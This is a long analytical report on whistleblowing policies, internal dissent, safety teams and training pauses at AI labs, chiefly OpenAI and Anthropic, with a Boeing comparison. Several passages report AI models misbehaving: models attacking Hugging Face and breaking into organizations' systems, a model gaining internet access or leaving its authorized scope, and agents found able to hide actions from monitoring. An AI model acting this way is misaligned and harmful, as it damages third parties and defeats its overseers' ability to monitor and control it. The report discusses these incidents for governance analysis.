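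OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced the earlier policy in January, gives AI safety concerns a separate process. An employee can raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The Compliance team reviews the concern with experts and can escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process is much more useful to a critic of the house view than a channel limited to noncompliance.

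The review is weaker than an investigation, though, and OpenAI says it isn't one. It is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. If an employee argues that a release is reckless, Compliance can close the matter once it confirms that the responsible executives knew the facts. OpenAI also reminds employees in the policy that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is true but would be just as true at a company making a terrible mistake.

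The two categories overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, the response may depend on whether the skip was intentional, which the employee who noticed it often won't know.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts these timelines among the main improvements, but they apply only to misconduct reports. OpenAI tells people who raise safety concerns when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. AIWI judged that the new version at least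 partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, and noted that the policy still provides no appeal.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation is unusually broad. It includes deliberately isolating someone, which is closer than dismissal to what employees feared in Milliken and colleagues' interviews. However, it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which gives managers an easy defense against complaints about ratings like those some Nuclear Regulatory Commission dissenters made. The company could guard against this by having someone outside the employee's team compare her ratings before and after she reported a breach.

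### Which other labs have published

In January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their policies. A month earlier it had also named the French developer Mistral. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the RSP, and the company handles other misconduct under policies that weren't public when AIWI reviewed it.

Some labs have policies that outsiders can't read. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI answered that it had a nonpublic policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. An unpublished policy may be good, but job applicants can't read it before joining, and outsiders can't point out conflicts of interest like the ones above.

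### Agreements that silenced people who left

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, and has since removed the terms.

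Such an agreement affects people long before they leave. A researcher who knows she will one day have to choose between her savings and her freedom to criticize has a reason not to become known as a critic. The agreement's effects are also hidden, because outsiders can't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who has signed.

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. OpenAI responded by citing its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is reasonable for reporting violations,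 but it was a poor answer to people worried about lawful decisions, because the policy OpenAI published four months later would have sent their concerns to the teams in charge.

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarizes their allegations that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their rights to whistleblower awards. Under OpenAI's current policy, staff are always free to report to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

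Some Anthropic severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic now commits in its RSP that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

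It is still unclear what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who says that a model's safeguards don't work is clearly raising one. But if she says that Anthropic's argument against pausing is a rationalization for making money, the company's lawyers could call that an attack on its motives instead. The policy would be clearer if it said that criticism of the company's strategy on catastrophic risk also counts.

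### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. AIWI points out that American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss an employee for almost any reason. It adds that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it explicitly grants them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Employees therefore depend heavily on the law for protection.

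California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter rules for those with large revenues. It bars these developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees disclose certain dangers or violations. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

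The large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous disclosures. They must give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates, and share disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. AIWI found neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports in OpenAI's written policy, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. It praised OpenAI for apparently opening its channel to all staff, not just those the law covers.

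SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports a breach of that framework is reporting a breach of the law. But Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its RSP, so a promise that appears only in the RSP may have no legal force. An employee should check which document contains the rule before assuming the statute protects her.

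An employee who alleges no breach at all can still qualify for protection if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Several other laws draw the line in a similar place:

| Law | Status | Must the employee allege a breach of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, if the catastrophic danger is specific and substantial |
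| New York, general labor law | In force | No, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | In force, broadened in January 2025 | No, on similar terms to New York |
| European Union, whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, though a reasonable suspicion is enough |
| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress in August 2026 | No, if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

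Whether these laws help a dissenter depends largely on the word "specific." An engineer who believes that next month's model will help people make a pathogen can probably meet that standard, but a colleague who believes that building frontier models makes the world more dangerous probably can't, even if he is right and the danger he describes is larger.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labor law. The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also covers contractors, job applicants and former employees. Leading developers have further obligations under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR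 (2026). The code lists telling staff about whistleblower policies every year as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

A federal law could also weaken state laws. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticizes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic has circulated. The bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if California's whistleblower section survived, employees could not invoke it for a breach of a safety framework that the state could no longer require.

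These laws also limit whom an employee can tell. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization and mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the dangers of letting the industry regulate itself. Koch, who founded AIWI, may be right, but OpenAI hasn't revealed what information the researchers shared or with whom, so outsiders can't judge whether they were whistleblowers or had been careless with secrets. In either case, SB 53 protects disclosures to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to nonprofits.

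Proving retaliation is hard too. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But an objection to a launch may not count as a protected disclosure unless it concerns the kind of danger the law describes.

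### Is it more dangerous to report internally?

AIWI gives two statistics that seem alarming together. 75% of successful cases at the SEC in 2021 involved people who had first reported internally, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented.

*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* states the first figure more precisely, as three-quarters of award recipients. The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to substantial penalties. In the 2021 fiscal year, it received more than 12,000 tips and paid 108 people. Its annual reports calculate the share who reported internally only among recipients who worked at the company in question. That share also includes people who hadn't reported internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

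The origin of the second figure is less clear. A month after publishing it, AIWI cited research by Kohn and colleagues for the similar claim that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Stephen Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer who leads the National Whistleblower Center. The SEC enforces only some of those laws, so the two claims cover slightly different cases, and neither covers everyone who reports a problem.

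Combining the two figures suggests, but doesn't establish, that reporting internally makes retaliation about six times as likely. If 75% of whistleblowers report internally first, there are three of them for every one who goes straight to the regulator. If 95% of retaliation victims reported internally, there are 19 for every one who didn't, and 19 divided by 3 is about six.

That calculation would work only if both percentages came from the same population, and they don't. Suppose that 1,000 employees report problems, 950 of them internally first, and that 4% of each group suffer retaliation. The victims would be 38 internal reporters and two others, so internal reporters would make up 95% of the victims even though both groups faced the same risk.

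Both figures also leave out the people for whom the internal channel worked best. Their report solved the problem, so they have no reason to approach the SEC or sue.

Internal reporting may still be riskier, since a company can't punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about. The law can also add to the risk: the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her employer isn't covered. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern is sensible whatever the true ratio is. An employee who works on safety in California has more protection than these figures suggest, because SB 53 covers many internal disclosures.

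### What a count of zero means

A company with few internal reports does not necessarily have few problems, though executives may assume it does. The best evidence on this comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), whose paper *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* analyzed more than a million internal reports from American public companies, using data from NAVEX. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

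The study doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports were also about ordinary workplace problems, which are very different from catastrophic risks. But the results suggest that a lab shouldn't be proud of receiving few reports, or reward managers for it.

Anthropic does not regularly publish a count of reports to its line, although it must already compile this information for its board. AIWI says that Anthropic informally shared some information about usage during a review with METR. AIWI recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation, and how satisfied reporters were.

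A count of zero would be stronger evidence that staff noticed no breaches if they were more likely to report what they see. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that staff noticed no breaches last year and that they noticed five. If each breach they notice has a 60% chance of being formally reported, five breaches would produce no reports only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). A count of zero would then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that staff noticed none from 50% to 99%. If the chance of reporting is only 5%, five breaches would produce no reports 77% of the time, and a count of zero would raise the estimate only to 56%.

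There is reason to suspect that the probability is low. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. Minor breaches do occur. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. A lab with a long policy and hundreds of staff should expect a few reports a year, even if they are only about missed deadlines.

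Employees may also be fixing problems informally, which would make zero reports less worrying. An anonymous survey can help distinguish these explanations by asking staff whether they noticed a possible breach in the past year, what they did about it, and whether anyone fixed it. If 20 people out of 400 noticed something and 18 of them got it fixed by talking to a colleague, informal fixes are working. If 15 of the 20 told nobody, the lab has a problem that its hotline statistics would not show.

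## Which practices last when they cost the company money

The record since 2024 only partly supports the expectation that companies will keep practices that only advise and rewrite those that can delay a product or take away staff. A lab's leaders have a strong incentive to change a rule that holds back a finished model for two months, because the delay could cost billions of dollars, while a poll or a premortem takes only some staff time. Anthropic did remove a pledge that could have forced it to pause, but OpenAI also closed teams that had no power to delay anything.

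### Safety teams without a veto

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Fortune found that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

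OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and moved its members into other departments. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had advised the company on how prepared it was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When he resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving.

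In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, a team of seven it had created in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. He became OpenAI's chief futurist and had left the company by August.

These teams did not last, even though none of them could stop a release. Their salaries don't explain much either. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the leading companies' spending on safety roles appears negligible compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Superalignment's claim on computing power was expensive because products need the same chips, but the other two teams made no comparable claim.

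A simpler explanation is that these teams depended on one or two senior people. Two of the three ended when their leaders resigned, and the third when its leader took another job. Ordinary turnover may also explain some of the closures. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists recent departures from OpenAI that had nothing to do with safety, including a chief operating officer and a chief revenue officer who had served for less than a year. A safety team that keeps operating doesn't make the news, so the known cases overstate how often such teams close.

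OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, and its findings could delay a release, so its case is the best test of the hypothesis among the four. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this the next day, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

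The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) points out that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of risk. She adds that no single team now sees all the risks together. But in April 2025 OpenAI had already described its preparedness work as spread across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governing it. The assessments continue, so this isn't a clear case of a company abolishing an inconvenient check, but the new arrangement does make colleagues less likely to object to a release as a group.

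### Rules that might have delayed a release

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on February 24, removed that promise. The policy now opens with Anthropic's explanation, an argument against pausing when competitors don't.

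In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. A policy that long takes more than two weeks to rewrite, so that assessment of Opus 4.6 can't have prompted the change by itself. But Anthropic gave up the pledge when keeping it was more likely than ever to cost the company money.

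Smaller changes fit the same pattern. After missing its evaluation deadline by three days in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

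Anthropic had a reasonable case for each of these changes. Evaluators who rush do worse work, and few companies could stop a skilled insider. The company also published every change, which is how outsiders know about them. Still, each change made it less likely that a rule would delay a model. An employee who had relied on the old rule to support her objection would have lost that support.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate, as it always could. But in February, employees lost a company obligation they could point to, so anyone who now thinks the company should pause has to persuade its leaders that a pause is wise.

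That same February, Anthropic expanded its procedure for reporting breaches of the policy, adding new channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the company made breaches easier to report in the same month that it removed the rule that would have been most expensive to keep. However, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can still refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on the risk from competitors, so the rewritten policy isn't purely advisory, and a refusal could be costly.

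### The pauses of 2026

If companies always avoided expensive delays, OpenAI would not have stopped work as often as it did in the summer and fall of 2026.

| OpenAI's decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some training of its latest models, announced August 18 | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| Hold back its largest planned training run | The same attack | Until August 28 |
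| Pause training of its most capable models in late September | A research model gained limited internet access | Until October 1 |
| Shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 19 |

These decisions had some commercial cost for OpenAI, particularly the last one, which left it without a planned flagship release while Anthropic was preparing to go public. But the training pauses were short, and a company can accept a delay of a week or two without changing its mind about whether to continue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the one it had just built.

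OpenAI's leaders also decided for themselves when to pause training and when to resume it. During the September pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had separately discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, and no published rule required OpenAI to wait for them to do so before resuming.

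Anthropic paused some of its own evaluations and training that summer, after its models broke into three organizations' systems during tests. In August it also raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A higher rating doesn't delay anything by itself, but publishing it was awkward while the company was preparing a stock offering. Staff could formally comment on the assessment. It is unclear whether their comments affected the rating, and the break-ins alone could have justified the change.

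It is hard to separate the influence of dissent from that of the incidents, because they coincided. Nolan presents the pauses as partly a response to growing concern among the companies' researchers. Earlier dissent, when critics had no incident to point to, offers a rough comparison. Leike's and Brundage's criticisms in 2024 didn't lead to a pause. On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public letter about constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and the company dropped its pause pledge fifteen days later. The pauses began only after models had attacked real companies.

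Dissent alone therefore doesn't seem to have been enough. It is harder to say whether the incidents would have been enough without dissent, since researchers inside the labs were already alarmed when the incidents happened. Someone also has to recognize an incident as serious and argue for a particular response. Two of the OpenAI researchers who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were safety specialists with a record of working closely with outside critics.

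### A resignation and a staff letter

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

That endorsement required less of Anthropic than it appears to. The signers wanted a way for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic's house view was already that an industry-wide slowdown would be much better than pausing alone. A company can sincerely support coordination and continue at full speed until its rivals agree to it. Endorsing a letter that asked each company to stop without waiting for the others would have been much harder.

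The letter did give leaders an idea they could use later. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced systems so safety work can catch up. By September the chief executives of both companies were using the word for their own plans.

Jacob Coxon attacked the house view directly when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers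 of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Two of his former colleagues then agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior staff worry more than junior ones. He added that the companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and distrust of rivals.

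Both statements are candid, and few companies would tolerate them from managers weeks before a planned listing, but they don't show that employees can safely dispute Anthropic's strategy. Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's description of the danger, which Anthropic's leaders largely share. Agreeing that AI could kill everyone is compatible with the house view, which holds that a dangerous technology should be in careful hands. Coxon departed from that view by claiming that Anthropic shouldn't be racing to build it.

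Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on September 12 with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators to work inside the labs. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators. These quick replies suggest that Coxon's posts mattered. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in favor of voluntary slowdowns and binding rules a few days earlier, so some leaders were already moving in this direction without Coxon.

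Unlike an internal memo, a public resignation threatens a company's ability to hire. Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies has worked remarkably well for the modest effort behind it, partly because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. Amodei also uses hiring to put pressure on rivals. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, the rivals become much more interested in adopting those practices.

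Public pressure also tends to produce partial concessions. After critics attacked the draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, the company said it would rewrite the language overriding state laws. Wiblin says the proposed changes still wouldn't let a state halt the training of a dangerous model. He also complains that people inside the company had little chance to object before the draft leaked, because Anthropic had promoted it privately.

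### Open culture or failed internal routes?

All this public criticism could mean that AI labs have unusually open cultures, or that people went public because nobody inside would listen. The right explanation is different for the letter and the resignation.

The letter's signers wanted competing companies to slow down together, which no internal channel at one company could have arranged. Going public was the sensible way to ask, so the letter is weak evidence about whether internal routes had failed. Many people signed, a lot of them senior, which is some evidence that they didn't expect to lose their jobs over it.

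Coxon complained about decisions his employer could have changed. It is unclear whether he first took the complaint to Anthropic's leaders, or what they said if he did. If he did and received a serious answer, his departure would show a disagreement that a good process failed to settle, which will sometimes happen. If he never raised it because he thought it was pointless, he would resemble the quarter of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees who kept quiet for that reason. Anthropic could learn which is more common by asking everyone who resigns whether they had objected to the company's strategy, to whom, and what happened next. It could then give the answers to the board.

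Shaya Zarkesh, another former employee, has described a problem that a better channel wouldn't fix. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team before leaving around the end of August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that the company's good intentions make it harder to compromise on speed. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify bending a safety principle to do so. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

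The same belief, that the world benefits from Anthropic staying in front, can make employees too suspicious of competitors. When OpenAI published data on the progress of its model training and proposed using it to measure the industry's pace, people at Anthropic could easily take this for a tactic. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) summarizes Zarkesh's explanation that if OpenAI were sincere about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider that belief. Zarkesh says he noticed how much this had shaped his judgment only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with outsiders. While he worked there, he had described the culture as a kind of hive mind.

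This is one person's recollection, and people who resign often become more critical of their old employer. But the account fits the research on groups that share a strong prior preference. A channel for objections doesn't help an employee who hasn't thought of any. If Zarkesh is right, a lab might get more dissent by sending its researchers to spend a month with people who reject the house view than by improving its objection forms.

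### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. Their dismissal shows how hard it is to judge openness from outside. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents both sides.

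Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason she was given was opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and hadn't been able to get it removed.

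OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, which asked the company to keep working with outside researchers. According to Wiblin, Wall Street Journal reporting suggests the dismissals began with an investigation into a leak.

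OpenAI may be right, and a company that has just suffered a serious security failure has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules. But employees who can't see OpenAI's evidence will judge by what they can see. One of the people it dismissed had named the idea behind the staff letter, and another had been the link to the outside investigators. As Morrison and Milliken would predict, colleagues may conclude that such work is dangerous even if it had nothing to do with the dismissals.

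A lab could limit this damage by having an independent lawyer review the evidence whenever it dismisses a safety researcher and publish a one-page finding on whether that evidence supports the stated reason. This would protect both the company's secrets and the employee, and the lawyer's fee would be very small compared with the harm from the suspicion it might prevent.

### After Anthropic's stock listing

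Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. If it decides to hold back a model, anyone can now see what that does to the share price.

Practices that cost the company money can also reduce the value of employees' shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. That is an average of about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares. If leaders delayed a model for two months and the share price fell by 3%, the average holding would lose $1.3 million, using the higher average. Someone who files an objection that could cause such a delay is asking her colleagues to risk that loss, and they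 may know she filed it. Early employees have far more at stake than recent ones.

The listing also changes the position of the LTBT, which can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Dissolving the trust would take the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more safety tests, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralize its control. Even with the founder veto, trustees may avoid a confrontation they could lose, and outsiders would not see them do so.

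A stock market listing helps dissenters in one respect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked and an engineer knew it didn't, she might now have federal protection for reporting it internally. The law wouldn't cover an employee who simply thinks the strategy is reckless. Anthropic has also made such a claim harder to bring by devoting 93 pages of its filing to risks, including the risk that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

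Early evidence of how the company behaves under this pressure is mixed. When trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe. He compared its approach to driving at 90 miles an hour when it could go 200, after previously driving at 60. Even by his own comparison, Anthropic is moving 50% faster than before. METR had recently found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

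About two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow some of the work on its next model for safety reasons, IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports. Zarkesh, though critical of the company, considers its decision to postpone the model's initial training a real investment in safety. But he says competition led Anthropic to reverse a plan to stop letting customers require it to keep none of their data. Keeping no data makes misuse harder to detect.

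A listed company can still choose an expensive delay. But executives made the choice in both directions, and they could reverse it next quarter. Anthropic has also grown from about 1,000 employees to 5,300 in two years, so at least four in five have joined since November 2024. Most of them worked under the old pause pledge only briefly, if at all, and may not miss it.

### Boeing's experience

Boeing has faced the same conflict for longer, with a product whose failures are much easier to see. Some of its engineers check aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. They can cause delays by withholding approval, but Boeing pays them. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

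In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, urged the head of the program to shut down production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he said he had seen the military stop operations over smaller safety problems, the executive replied that the military isn't a profit-making organization. Boeing kept the factory running, and two of the aircraft crashed within the next nine months, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed the design of a flight control system, so a halt at the factory might not have prevented the crashes, but the case shows managers failing to act on a warning when doing so would have been expensive.

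After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing introduced Speak Up, a program that lets employees report safety concerns confidentially. Congress also ordered a review of the company's safety culture. An expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents, ran seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety, and doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured that employees could speak openly without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the engineers who work on the FAA's behalf so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them. The panel considered this an improvement but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Five years after a disaster that cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and despite scrutiny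 from Congress, the company still hadn't convinced its staff that speaking up was safe.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said that spring that reports to Speak Up, its employee reporting program, were running more than 500% above the previous year's level. That could mean that employees trusted the program more, that they had noticed more problems, or that managers had finally told them to use it. The program couldn't slow production of the aircraft, which the FAA capped at 38 a month.

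The comparison is limited because everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, but people at an AI lab may disagree about whether an incident was a warning. AI labs also have no regulator that can cap their output, so more depends on what their own leaders are willing to hear.

### Cost, power and record

The hypothesis needs amending. Advisory procedures tend to survive, but advisory teams often don't. Companies have delayed several times when their leaders could decide whether to delay and for how long. Anthropic gave up a rule that would have taken that decision away from its leaders. The table is based on a few cases at two companies, supplemented by cases from government agencies where no lab has a record.

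| Practice | Cost to the company | Power to delay a product | Record under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff poll | Hours of staff time, and embarrassment if it leaks | None | Anthropic kept surveying staff about its models but came to rely on the results less |
| Devil's advocacy or premortem | Hours to days | None | Untested, since no lab is known to have used either on its house view |
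| Internal red team | Salaries, and time spent fixing what it finds | None of its own | Anthropic's team is still at work, but the policy doesn't guarantee its role |
| Dedicated safety team | Salaries, and sometimes scarce computing power | Usually none | OpenAI closed three between May 2024 and February 2026 |
| External review | Staff time and some exposure of secrets | None under Anthropic's rules | Both companies expanded it in 2026, though OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's contact |
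| Dissent channel | Time to reply, and more if the decision waits | Rarely | At government agencies, leaders usually answered and kept their policy |
| Noncompliance reporting | Investigations | Only if leaders act on the report | Anthropic expanded it in the same month it removed its pause pledge |
| Binding pause pledge | Potentially months of lost sales | Yes | Anthropic removed it in February 2026, before it had forced a pause |
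| Pause at leaders' discretion | Days or weeks of training, or a postponed release | Yes | OpenAI used it repeatedly after incidents and worrying tests |
| Public letter or resignation | Damage to reputation and hiring | None directly | Leaders promised a slower pace and outside evaluators, but only after serious incidents |
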